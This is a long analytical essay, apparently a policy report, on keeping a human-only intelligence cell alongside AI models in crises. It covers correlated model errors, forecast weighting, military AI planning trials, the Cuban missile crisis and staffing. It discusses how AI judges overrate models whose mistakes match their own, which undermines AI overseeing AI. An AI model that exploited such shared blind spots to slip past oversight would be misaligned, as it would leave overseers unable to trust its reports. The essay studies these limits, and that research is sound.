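Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer. On a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, each question had three wrong options, so picking among them at random would produce a match a third of the time, but the models matched 60 per cent of the time. On a larger leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they matched 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent for random picks.

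Some wrong options are tempting, and people might choose them too, so *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* adjusts for how often other models pick the same wrong answer to each question. This helps identify which models are related, but an error repeated in three papers would mislead a president just as badly if the models made it because it was tempting rather than because they were related.

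Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure, because accurate models agree often simply by being right. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time would both be right on 81 per cent of questions even if their errors were unrelated. The measure removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

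A value of 0 means two models are no more alike than their accuracy implies, and a positive value means their mistakes overlap. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern even after allowing for shared developers and architectures.

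Most of those models are now old. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, pick the better of two answers in 400 cases. The models were right about 92 per cent of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, on a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means errors on exactly the same cases. If n equally good models have an average error correlation of ρ, the number of independent models that would give an equally precise average is:

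n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For these three models, the result is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Using models from different companies made little difference. Pairs of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports the reverse of the trend that Goel and colleagues found. On its 62 tasks, the errors of Claude and Gemini, the two best models tested, had a correlation of only 0.12, while the correlation among the weaker models averaged 0.90. This result involves only one pair of strong models, but it shows that an agency can't assume an error correlation measured on one task will hold for another.

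An average over pairs can also hide the worst failures, where every model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, ran 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 per cent, so no vote among them could have produced the right answer. An estimate based on the correlations between pairs predicted only 2.3 per cent. Those correlations can't distinguish many small overlaps from a few problems that every model gets wrong.

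Chen also asked models the same science questions in two formats. No question stumped every model when the models could choose from a list of options, but 10 of 79 did without the list. Part of this difference is luck, since at least one of several dozen models will often guess right from a short list. But a president in a crisis has no list of explanations that is sure to include the true one, so the result without options is probably a better guide to how models would perform there.

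### Why their mistakes overlap

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so a false belief that is common online can reach all the models. They then make the models helpful in similar ways, mainly by rewarding answers that people or other models prefer. Developers also train some models on the outputs of others, and the web pages they collect increasingly contain AI-written text. An error could therefore pass from one company's model to a rival's without either company noticing.

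Some of these links are visible in the data. In the Kim study, two models from the same company matched on their wrong answers 2 to 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and a shared architecture added nearly 8 points. Other links are not public. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. An agency that bought both to get a second opinion would have gained almost nothing from the second model.

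The most important cause is harder to identify. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar mistakes was stronger in models tuned to follow instructions, which suggests that the later stages of training contribute. But when Hossain and colleagues gave three small models further training with a common reinforcement-learning method, the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly.

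The value of an AI-free channel depends partly on why models fail together. If they do so because some questions are hard for anyone, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of isolated teams, people will probably fail on those questions too. But people might get the questions right if the shared failures come from how companies train the models. Neither study found that difficulty explained much of the overlap. However, Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by how often weaker models failed, which is only a rough guide to what a human analyst would find hard.

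### Do people make different mistakes?

On some tasks, two AI models judge more alike than a person and a model do. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) asked people and image-recognition programs to identify distorted pictures, and estimated how closely their confidence in each possible label was correlated. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a program, 0.65 to 0.75 between two programs, and about 0.7 between two people. A person paired with a program usually did better than two people or two programs, so the benefit came from combining human and machine judgments. A second group of people would have been no more independent of the first than one program was of another.

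Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, found a wider gap. They showed 171 neuroscientists and 15 language models pairs of research summaries, one with altered results, and asked which was real. The models were right 81 per cent of the time and the experts 63 per cent. The difficulty of the questions had a correlation of 0.75 between one model and another, but only 0.15 between models and experts. The true correlation between models and experts is probably higher, because each question received only about five human answers, too few to measure its difficulty precisely.

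*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* reports an experiment in which the same questions tended to be hard for people and models. People's accuracy on each question correlated with the models' at 0.50 to 0.71, about as strongly as the models' accuracy correlated with one another's (0.45 to 0.69). Another experiment in the paper suggested the opposite.

Forecasts of world events are closer to intelligence work, but correlations between forecasting errors are easy to misread. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 yes-or-no questions about events to GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 1.5 Pro and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human crowds, a range taken from earlier research on different questions. That comparison is unfair to the models. Two forecasters who answer "50 per cent" to every question make identical errors, whether or not each event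 happens. Part of the 0.77 therefore reflects events that nobody could foresee, and people answering the same questions might well have had an error correlation above 0.3.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared people with GPT-5. When both predicted the results of 43 social-science experiments, their errors had a correlation of 0.22. On questions from ForecastBench, an ongoing test of forecasting skill, the correlation was 0.96. But the human forecasts on those questions had twice the squared error of always answering "50 per cent", so the data may be faulty and the 0.96 deserves little weight.

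People in these studies also had less in common than the staff of an intelligence agency. Analysts often hold similar degrees, take the same training courses, read the same cables and know what their superiors believe. Most of the American agencies reached the same wrong conclusion about Iraq in 2002 without any help from a language model. Models may have learned such opinions too. Spiro found that before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters tended to be too high or too low on much the same subjects as the models (a correlation of 0.87, though this covers only five subject areas). A correlation of 0.3 between a human team and a model is therefore plausible if the team has its own evidence and its own view of the adversary, but much less plausible if it starts from the agency's standing assessment.

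### When a less accurate source still helps

Suppose a president wants to know how many launchers have left their garrisons. A model's estimate has a typical error of σ₁, a human team's has a typical error of σ₂, and the correlation between the errors is ρ. Neither source is consistently too high or too low. If the president's staff give the team's figure a weight of w and the model's a weight of 1 − w, the variance of the combined estimate, which is its average squared error, is:

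(1 − w)²σ₁² + w²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

The weight that makes this as small as possible is:

w = (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

The denominator is positive unless the two sources always make the same error, so the team should get a positive weight only if ρ is below σ₁/σ₂. A team as accurate as the model helps unless its errors are identical to the model's. A team whose errors are twice as large helps only if ρ is below 0.5. Above the threshold, the team's error is mostly a larger version of the model's, and the staff would do better to ignore the team's figure.

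In an invented example, the model has an error variance of 1. The human team is less accurate, with σ₂ = 1.5, but its errors have a correlation of only 0.3 with the model's. The formula gives the team a weight of (1 − 0.45) / (1 + 2.25 − 0.9), or 0.23, and the variance falls to 0.87. If a second model replaces the team, with the same accuracy as the first and an error correlation of 0.8, the variance falls only to 0.90. The human team is slightly more useful here, but small changes in the numbers reverse the ranking.

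| What the staff add to the first model | σ₂ | ρ | Best weight | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human team | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| Second model | 1 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Human team with more shared assumptions | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| Less accurate human team | 2 | 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| Human team that starts from the same assessment | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.00 |
| More accurate human team | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
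| Second model with less similar errors | 1 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.78 |

With σ₂ at 1.5, the human team beats the original second model only if its correlation with the first model is below about 0.36. The last row uses the correlation that Hossain and colleagues measured for three leading models. They measured it on right-or-wrong answers, so it doesn't transfer exactly to numerical estimates, but it is low enough to put the second model well ahead of the original human team. The case for using people therefore depends on numbers that an agency would have to measure for its own questions.

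The weight given to each source matters too. If the staff give the model and the original human team equal weight, the variance rises to 1.04, higher than with the model alone. To avoid this, they need some idea of how good each source is. Byun and Wilder prove that when an added source's quality is uncertain and its errors are positively correlated with those of the existing source, using it is sure to help in far fewer situations.

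Their social-science data also show that the gain can be small. GPT-5's squared error was almost three times the human forecasters', but a correlation of 0.22 still justified giving it some weight. Rescaling the human forecasts to fit the actual results halved their error. Adding GPT-5's forecasts with a deliberately cautious rule then cut the error by only another 3 per cent.

The formula applies only to numerical estimates, not to a disagreement over what a verb means.

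### People, models and mixtures as forecasters

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and answering "50 per cent" every time scores 0.25. *Foresight Arena* (2026) recounts early ForecastBench results in which superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, scored 0.096 and members of the public scored 0.121. The best models of 2024 scored 0.122 when given a human crowd's forecasts on some of the questions, and 0.136 without them.

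The gap has since narrowed. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) reviews 2025 work in which the best human forecasters still outperformed individual frontier models. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a system that matched superforecasters by searching for evidence on sub-questions, reconciling the results and correcting its own over- or underconfidence. Newer models may already forecast better than superforecasters.

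Some of the models' skill may come from copying people, however. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model can find human forecasts or betting odds in its training data or through a web search and repeat them. No public market would cover the movements of a secret missile unit, so a model might do worse in a crisis than its published scores suggest.

Crowds of models can forecast well. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) cites an experiment in which the median forecast of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people, though on only 31 questions. Crowds work because individual errors partly cancel out, which happens less if the models all give the same answer. Ding and Guo (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four leading models forecast all 104 matches of the tournament. The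 models picked the same most likely result in 92 per cent of the matches, and none had a better Brier score than the betting market. Many matches have an obvious favourite, which explains some of the agreement. Yet the models' returns on their imaginary bets ranged from a loss of 18 per cent to a gain of 10 per cent, so models that agree on what will happen may still give a leader different advice.

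*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact identity to explain why disagreement helps. If a group's forecast is the average of its members' forecasts, its squared error equals the members' average squared error minus their average squared distance from the group's forecast. Suppose one forecaster says 60 per cent, another says 80 per cent and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The group's forecast of 70 per cent has a squared error of 0.09, and the difference of 0.01 is due to their disagreement. The group's error is lower than the members' average, but in this example it is still higher than that of the forecaster who said 80 per cent.

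Aitchison and colleagues then searched for the best mixture of five forecasts on 113 questions. Grok 4 was the third most accurate model alone, but leaving it out of the mixture lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where a perfect forecast scores 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, because the two were nearly interchangeable. The search and the scoring used the same questions, so the gains are probably slightly overstated.

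People can also fill the role that Grok played. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that adding less accurate human experts improved every team of language models on a version of the neuroscience test. A person paired with a model also did better than two models together, but the three models were different sizes of Llama 2, so human partners were compared only with closely related models. Adding people no longer reliably helped when the method ignored each member's stated confidence. The people writing a human-only paper should therefore say how confident they are, and someone should check over time whether their confident judgements are right more often.

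One could argue for letting the people use AI instead. The survey of forecasting agents mentions a preregistered study in which AI assistance made human forecasts more accurate, even when the experimenters had told the assistant to be overconfident. Assisted forecasters would make a better first source, but their errors would presumably move closer to the model's, which might make them less useful as a second opinion.

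### What eight vendors would add

The Pentagon cleared eight vendors for its most classified networks in May 2026, which makes a second opinion from several models practical. However, using several vendors protects much less against errors the models share than against a dispute with one supplier. If eight equally good models had the error correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured, they would be equivalent to about 1.6 independent models, and adding more models could never raise that above 1.8. In the invented example, where the models' correlation is 0.8, eight models reduce the variance to 0.83, while two models and the human team reduce it to 0.81.

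Asking several different models is at least better than asking one model repeatedly. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models estimate unfamiliar quantities. Thirty answers from one model were worth about 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models were worth about 1.65.

How an agency combines the answers also matters. On a harder set of questions, Chen found that a majority vote among three models was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best of the three, because the weaker models outvoted it. Among models of similar quality, a varied group beat repeated answers from the best model by about 3 points. A second test by Hossain and colleagues asked models to judge which answers were safer. The three leading models were individually right 71 per cent of the time, but their majority vote was right only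 68 per cent of the time.

Asking one model to review another's work has similar limits. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates weaker models, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues found that judges give higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after allowing for accuracy.

An agency could look for a second model that is unlike its main one. In the 400 cases that Hossain and colleagues used, leading models and small open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) had an error correlation of just 0.07. This challenges the case for a human team, since an agency could run such a small model cheaply on its own computers. But the small models were right only 66 per cent of the time, against 89 per cent for the leading ones. On those averages, a small model that disagreed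 with a leading one would be right about one time in six. A human team could also phone a military attaché or remember how the missile force behaved last spring, which the small model couldn't do.

Changing the instructions is easier still, but it works less reliably. Byun and Wilder tried several prompts meant to make models reason differently from people. Contrarian instructions changed the correlation on the social-science experiments from 0.22 to −0.34, and a negative correlation is useful in a second source. But the correlation became negative in only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and task.

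Several models are probably most useful for flagging disagreements for people to check. At least one model was right on 95 per cent of the maths problems in Chen's study, while the best single model was right on 84 per cent. On another set of questions, the automatic methods Chen tried for choosing the right model did little better than always using the best one. People can investigate a disagreement, though, and checking one takes far less work than redoing the whole analysis. If seven models translate the verb in the launcher order as "rehearse" and one translates it as "make ready", a linguist knows which ten seconds of the recording to replay. This could catch the error without a standing human cell. It would fail if all eight chose "rehearse" because it is the more common meaning in their training text, or if all eight received the same English transcript.

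Questions with known answers, like those for comparing parallel teams, would also show which vendors' models make different mistakes. The Pentagon would need to count how often both models in each pair miss the same question, and how often all eight do, then choose the second model by those results rather than by vendor. But according to Kane and Chaudhry, the department hasn't expanded its staff or facilities for evaluating models to match the longer list of vendors. A human-only team should take the same test, because otherwise nobody would know whether its correlation with the models was nearer 0.3 or 0.7.

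## What does human-only analysis cost in time and staff during a crisis?

A human team that makes different mistakes from the models can help a president only if its assessment arrives before the decision. In a crisis lasting days, the team can usually finish in time, and the main burden is staffing. In a crisis lasting hours, finishing in time depends on whether a suitable analyst is already on duty. If the president has only minutes, the team can contribute only what it wrote beforehand.

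### Minutes, hours and days

Missile warning leaves the least time. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly from Russia to the United States, and one launched from a nearby submarine takes less. Once officers have checked the sensors and reached the president, perhaps ten minutes remain. A human-only cell could still help by keeping a written assessment, updated every week or so, of how likely a surprise attack is and what the adversary would do first. If the cell had written that the adversary would send its submarines to sea before attacking, but most of them were in port, the president would have a reason to suspect a false alarm.

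An incident at sea usually leaves hours for analysis. Suppose a rival's frigate fires on a friendly patrol boat at two in the morning, and the president wants to respond by noon. The most useful question is probably whether the captain had orders to fire. An analyst who knows that navy could perhaps write a page on this in two or three hours, but would lose much of the morning if the agency first had to reach the analyst at home. The case of the dispersing launchers also leaves hours if a commander has to decide before dawn whether to alert forces.

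A blockade or a mobilisation takes days or weeks because ships and troops move slowly. That gives people time to examine the original sources behind their main judgements and to argue about a draft.

### The estimates of October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis shows how quickly people can work without AI models. President Kennedy learned on 16 October 1962 that the Soviet Union was building missile sites in Cuba, and he announced a naval blockade on the 22nd. The CIA's *Part II Crisis October 16 28 Documents 46 107* lists evaluations of the missile threat dated 17 and 18 October and an estimate of Soviet reactions dated the 19th.

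On 18 October the CIA's director, John McCone, asked the heads of the intelligence agencies to analyse the effects of three possible American policies: accepting the missiles, blockading Cuba, or taking military action ranging from an air strike to an invasion (*Memorandum by McCone, October 18*). He wanted the answer the next morning, and the estimate of Soviet reactions is dated 19 October.

A further estimate followed on 20 October, and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, used it that day when the National Security Council debated the blockade. According to JFK: The Last Speech's *Appendix Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (2026), McNamara pointed out that the analysts did not expect the Russians to use force to push their ships through. The analysts were right. McNamara also cited Charles Bohlen, an experienced diplomat who expected Moscow to limit itself to political measures at the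 United Nations. Asking a trusted specialist uses fewer resources than any other form of human-only analysis and takes only as long as a telephone call.

The analysts were fast but not necessarily reliable. On 22 October, Abbot Smith told McCone in *Memorandum from Acting Director of the Office of National Estimates Smith* that the office did not believe the Soviets would promise to withdraw the missiles, but they did so six days later. The memo was about the reaction to Kennedy's announcement, so Smith may have meant only the first response, but a hurried reader could easily have taken it as a longer-term forecast.

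More time had not helped analysts in September. In their estimate of 19 September, the agencies judged that the Soviets were unlikely to put strategic offensive weapons in Cuba, as Michael Douglas Smith recounts in *The Perils of Analysis* (2007). Sherman Kent, who ran the office that drafted the estimate, describes its pace in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964) as faster than routine but far slower than a crash effort. The October analysts had photographs of the missile sites, which probably mattered more to their accuracy than how quickly either paper was written.

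Kennedy had six days partly because he kept the discovery secret. A president today might have fewer, since journalists could see the same sites in commercial satellite images. The 1962 analysts also didn't have to compete with a faster, AI-assisted staff. If one had delivered an estimate within an hour of the photographs, Kennedy might have made up his mind before Friday.

### How much faster is a staff with AI?

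The US Air Force has published the most figures, from a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams get about two weeks to build planning tools, which military staff then try on invented battles. After the first experiment, in the summer of 2025, the Air Force claimed that AI had made planning seven times as fast without adding mistakes.

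In the second experiment, human staff and AI tools planned strikes on a set of targets with a given set of aircraft and weapons. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. The AI tools were about 400 times as fast per plan, but some of their plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, so finding them takes an expert.

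The Pentagon gives a more favourable account. Two companies each produced over 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, and these were about as accurate as people's. In one case, however, only 70 per cent of a tool's recommendations were valid, though a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 bad ones, and checking them all at a minute each would take 100 hours. A commander needs somebody to check only the chosen solution, but that check takes as long as it did before.

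In the third experiment, the trial at Nellis, 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48 per cent of the human planners'. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) explains that the people were at a disadvantage because the organisers deliberately chose problems outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. Participants also forgot or misremembered parts of the roughly 20 pages of documents that everyone received beforehand. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. A cell that had followed one missile force for years would be in nearly the opposite position.

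The 97 per cent figure is also for the best of several tools. The official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), lists seven development teams but gives no such figure for the other six. The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so organisers had to add its effects by hand.

Drawing up plans is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how to reach an executable plan. If all 13 took equally long, which they surely don't, doing one of them instantly would shorten the whole process by about 8 per cent. Developers are working on the other steps, so the time saved will grow. But a speed-up measured on one step is a bad estimate of how much sooner a leader can decide.

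The 2026 experiments so far provide more evidence on speed than on accuracy. In May the Air Force combined several companies' tools into one system. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), an air battle manager said that one tasking had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour without the tool, and that they could do five or six in that time with it. The team did the unaided work a week earlier, so practice may explain some of the improvement. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), the officer in charge said that the analysis was still under way and that early trends showed much faster decisions. Henley's official account of a later sprint, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, says that software measured runs with and without the companies' tools, but it gives no speeds or error rates. The organisers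 now plan more ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, which would be much closer to judging an adversary's intentions.

### What the staff colleges found

*AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), written by instructors and students who took part, describes a November 2025 exercise in which 32 officers in two groups used AI to play out a campaign in the Pacific. They completed nine turns in under three hours, while parallel groups without AI completed one or two. The article calls this a fivefold increase. But nine seems to be the total for both AI groups, which would mean each completed four or five turns, or two to five times as many as a group without AI.

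The AI groups also identified 40 per cent more risks and possible developments, including a fuel shortage that the officers planning supplies had missed. The groups had to correct the model repeatedly, for example when it underestimated how many missiles the enemy would fire at once. Each correction took about a minute but depended on officers who could tell that the losses looked too low.

Another trial at the same college suggests that officers' instincts need checking too. In Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026), detailed instructions made the model favour friendly forces, and a shorter prompt gave more realistic results. On one turn, three friendly companies attacked more than five enemy companies and kept 75 per cent of their strength, which the staff thought far too optimistic. The model had counted the full effect of the available artillery and aircraft, whereas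 the staff had unconsciously assumed that this support would achieve little. When they told the model to assume weak support, friendly strength fell to 55 per cent. A human-only team would be slower and might also never have noticed its own assumption.

The Marine Corps Command and Staff College gave a few students a language model in four of its five planning exercises in 2024–25. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) studied the exercises through surveys and usage records and did not measure speed or errors. Students used the model most at the start, when they were analysing the mission, and when working outside their specialities. For example, an artillery officer was much keener to consult it when assigned to plan supplies. Students working in their own field often found its answers redundant. If the same is true of intelligence analysts, experts would lose less than novices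 by working without AI, and a human-only cell should consist of experts.

Using AI first can also waste time. In a game at the Army War College in July 2025, a team asked a system running GPT-4o for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) reports that the players took half an hour to realise that the plan ignored limits on resources. Even then, one of them defended it, saying "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and it concerns one team and a model that is now old.

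In a week-long game at the same college two months earlier, the system guessed at movement times instead of calculating them, reasoned badly about geography, and failed to retain earlier exchanges (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025, *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*). These faults would be a weak reason to keep a human-only team now, because commercial models later took the college's final oral examination and no examiner failed any of them (U.S. Army War College, *Can AI Pass the US Army War College*).

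These experiments suggest that AI-assisted staffs can produce plans at least two to six times as fast as human-only staffs, and complete narrow tasks hundreds of times as fast, so a human-only cell should expect to finish later. None of the experiments timed intelligence analysts assessing an adversary's intentions.

### Faster papers and slower leaders

Using AI can lengthen a leader's decision even when it shortens the staff work. Chivvis and Kavanagh concluded this from their workshop on a Taiwan blockade, where the experts stopped to question the imaginary AI assistant before they would rely on its advice. They also had more material to weigh and authenticate because of the assistant.

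The use of AI elsewhere in the crisis could add to the delay. In the workshop's scenario, a false video showed Chinese security forces arresting Taiwan's president. Leaders would have to find out whether such a video was real while the public demanded a response. They might also wonder whether a person or a machine had ordered the adversary's latest move. A human-only cell can't remove these problems, though a specialist on Taiwan might spot a mistake in the video.

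The delay would probably shrink as leaders got used to such an assistant. Chivvis and Kavanagh think the delay could make the United States lose the initiative, but could also be worthwhile if leaders use the time to test their assumptions.

This finding weakens the argument that a president has no time to wait for people. If the president's advisers spend two hours asking what supports a model's assessment that the launchers are on exercise, a human-only paper that takes two hours adds no delay. Its writers can also explain it at the meeting. But a second paper causes its own delays, especially if it disagrees with the main one. The note on what divides the two papers would reduce those delays more than faster drafting would.

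### Twenty-six people for five desks

Because a crisis can begin at any hour, a desk may need to be staffed for all 168 hours of the week. An analyst with a 40-hour week has perhaps 32 hours for analysis after leave, illness, training and administration, so one such desk needs 168 / 32, or 5.25 people. A cell with five desks, such as those covering an adversary's leadership, missile force, navy, communications and imagery, needs about 26. Time spent practising analysis without AI would raise the number further.

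Few agencies would pay for this, but the cell doesn't need every specialist on duty overnight. A desk staffed only during office hours needs 40 / 32, or 1.25, people.

| Arrangement for five desks | People needed | On duty at 3 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| All five around the clock | 26 | Five analysts |
| One around the clock, four in office hours | 10 | One analyst, who can call in the others |
| All five in office hours | 6 | Nobody |

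The middle arrangement seems the most sensible. A standing cell of 12 people could staff all five desks around the clock during a crisis if each worked 70 hours a week. They could probably keep this up for the 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis, but not for a two-month mobilisation. They would also make more mistakes as they tired, which would undermine a team meant to catch other people's errors.

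In the launcher example, the night analyst might not know the language of the intercept. The cell would then need a linguist on duty or close by, and covering one language around the clock takes another 5.25 people.

Money is a smaller problem. If each person costs $250,000 a year, including a secure office, 26 people cost $6.5 million and ten cost $2.5 million. Agencies with budgets in the billions can afford either, although the Army closed its red-team school to save the smaller amount.

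The scarcer resource is people who have a clearance, speak the language and have followed one country's forces for years. If an agency has 40 such specialists on the adversary, putting ten in the cell takes a quarter of them from the main staff. Less experienced colleagues would take over some of their work and, if they behaved like the Marine students, would rely on the model more. The cell could therefore make the main assessment worse, and the agency should count this among its drawbacks.

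Recent cuts make regional specialists harder to spare. In May 2025 The Washington Post reported that the Trump administration planned to cut about 1,200 positions at the CIA over several years, and thousands more at other agencies. That August Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced that her office would shrink by more than 40 per cent. It isn't clear from these totals how many regional specialists have left, but a manager with fewer analysts will find it harder to assign ten of them to a cell that may usually agree with everyone else.

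AI could offset some of this demand by freeing staff elsewhere. The Army's 20-person targeting cell saved far more posts than any human-only cell would need. But Wilcox and Pfaff point out that the Army hasn't yet changed its staff structures to reflect such savings, and a targeting officer can't become an expert on a foreign leadership in a few months.

### Getting the paper in before the decision

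An agency can avoid much of the delay by starting both teams at once. If the main staff needs two hours and the cell needs six, both finish within six hours, instead of eight if they work in sequence. If the president won't decide for six hours anyway, the second opinion causes no delay.

The main staff should also be free to send its paper without the cell's approval. Canter (2026), in *Automating the Action Officer*, warns that uneven automation leaves teams that depend on each other working at very different speeds. A slow cell in the approval chain would hold up everyone else, and they would soon look for ways around it.

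Work done before the crisis saves the most time. The cell could keep a fixed list of ten warning questions and update each answer every two weeks. At eight hours per answer, this would take 40 hours a week, or the time of 1.25 people. When the launchers move, the cell would already have a page on how that force behaves in exercises and would need to write only what is different this time.

Prepared answers can also mislead. The estimate of September 1962 was less than a month old when the crisis began, and anyone who relied on it would have started out believing that the missiles were unlikely. Each answer should therefore list the evidence that would overturn it, such as a photograph of a launch site, so that the duty analyst knows when to discard it.

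McCone's request of 18 October shows the value of a narrow question and a fixed deadline. The agencies had about a day to consider three policies, so they didn't spend the first morning deciding what to write about. But the three policies did not include a deal with Moscow. Two days later, McNamara told the National Security Council that the United States could get the missiles removed only by offering something in return, and the crisis did end with a bargain. A narrow question saves time partly by leaving things out, so the cell should keep a few lines in its paper for any option or explanation the question omitted.

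The cell could promise a paragraph after one hour, a page after four and a full paper the next morning. Each version should list what the cell hasn't yet checked. In the launcher case, the cell might write in the first paragraph only that its linguist finds the verb ambiguous and that nobody should rely on "rehearse" until a second linguist has listened. This would be more useful in the first hour than a polished paper the next day.

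Sometimes the leader will still have to choose between waiting for the cell and acting. Suppose the main assessment has a 7 per cent chance of being wrong, and the cell would find the error and convince the leader in a quarter of those cases. Waiting would then prevent a mistake in 1.75 per cent of crises. If each hour of delay has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing equally serious harm, the leader should be willing to wait up to three and a half hours, or less if the cell also raises false alarms. The hourly risk is probably much lower than 0.5 per cent in a blockade, and far higher once missiles may be in the air.

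## How do analysts keep the ability to work without AI?

A cell that promises a paragraph within an hour needs analysts who can write it without AI. An agency could run short of such analysts because experienced ones may lose skills they no longer use, and new ones who have had AI since their first week may never acquire them. Experienced analysts can probably recover these skills with practice, but new analysts need to be taught them from the beginning.

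Newcomers are easy to overlook now because almost every analyst who joined before 2024 learned the job without language models. By 2036, hardly any analyst with less than 12 years' service will have learned it that way.

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether intelligence analysts get worse at unaided work after using AI. The best evidence comes from pilots, doctors and programmers, and some of it applies to analysts better than the rest.

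### Pilots who lost track of the flight

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, mostly in highly automated aircraft. They flew with and without the autopilot, and navigated with and without the flight computer. The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument faults, then introduced such faults.

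The pilots' hand skills held up well, although only two of the 16 ever practised with all the aids off. Their thinking held up much worse. Without the flight computer, only one pilot got through the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged when to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. The pilots lost track of where they were and what had to happen next, even though they remembered how to work the old equipment (15 of the 16 could tune the radio beacons).

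The altimeter fault is the closest parallel to a bad translation. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but five never checked the other altimeters, and 12 followed the faulty one until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude. Similarly, an analyst's doubt that "rehearse" is the right word helps little unless he or she replays the recording.

Casner and colleagues tested each pilot once and had no comparison group, so some of the 16 may always have been weak navigators. They describe an older experiment that gives better evidence of skill loss. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. The trainees' hand-eye skills survived, but their ability to recall procedures, do mental calculations and recognise abnormal situations deteriorated significantly. *Flying the Needles* (2016),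 which tested 126 airline pilots on a manual approach, reports that automation erodes hand skills too.

Analysis consists almost entirely of the kind of thinking that faded fastest. However, an analyst with an AI assistant still reads and argues all day, whereas a pilot on an automated flight may have little to do. That difference could matter a lot. In the 747 simulator, pilots whose minds wandered more tended to make more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). This suggests, though from only 16 pilots, that people who follow the machine's work closely keep more of the skill.

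### Colonoscopies in Poland and Norway

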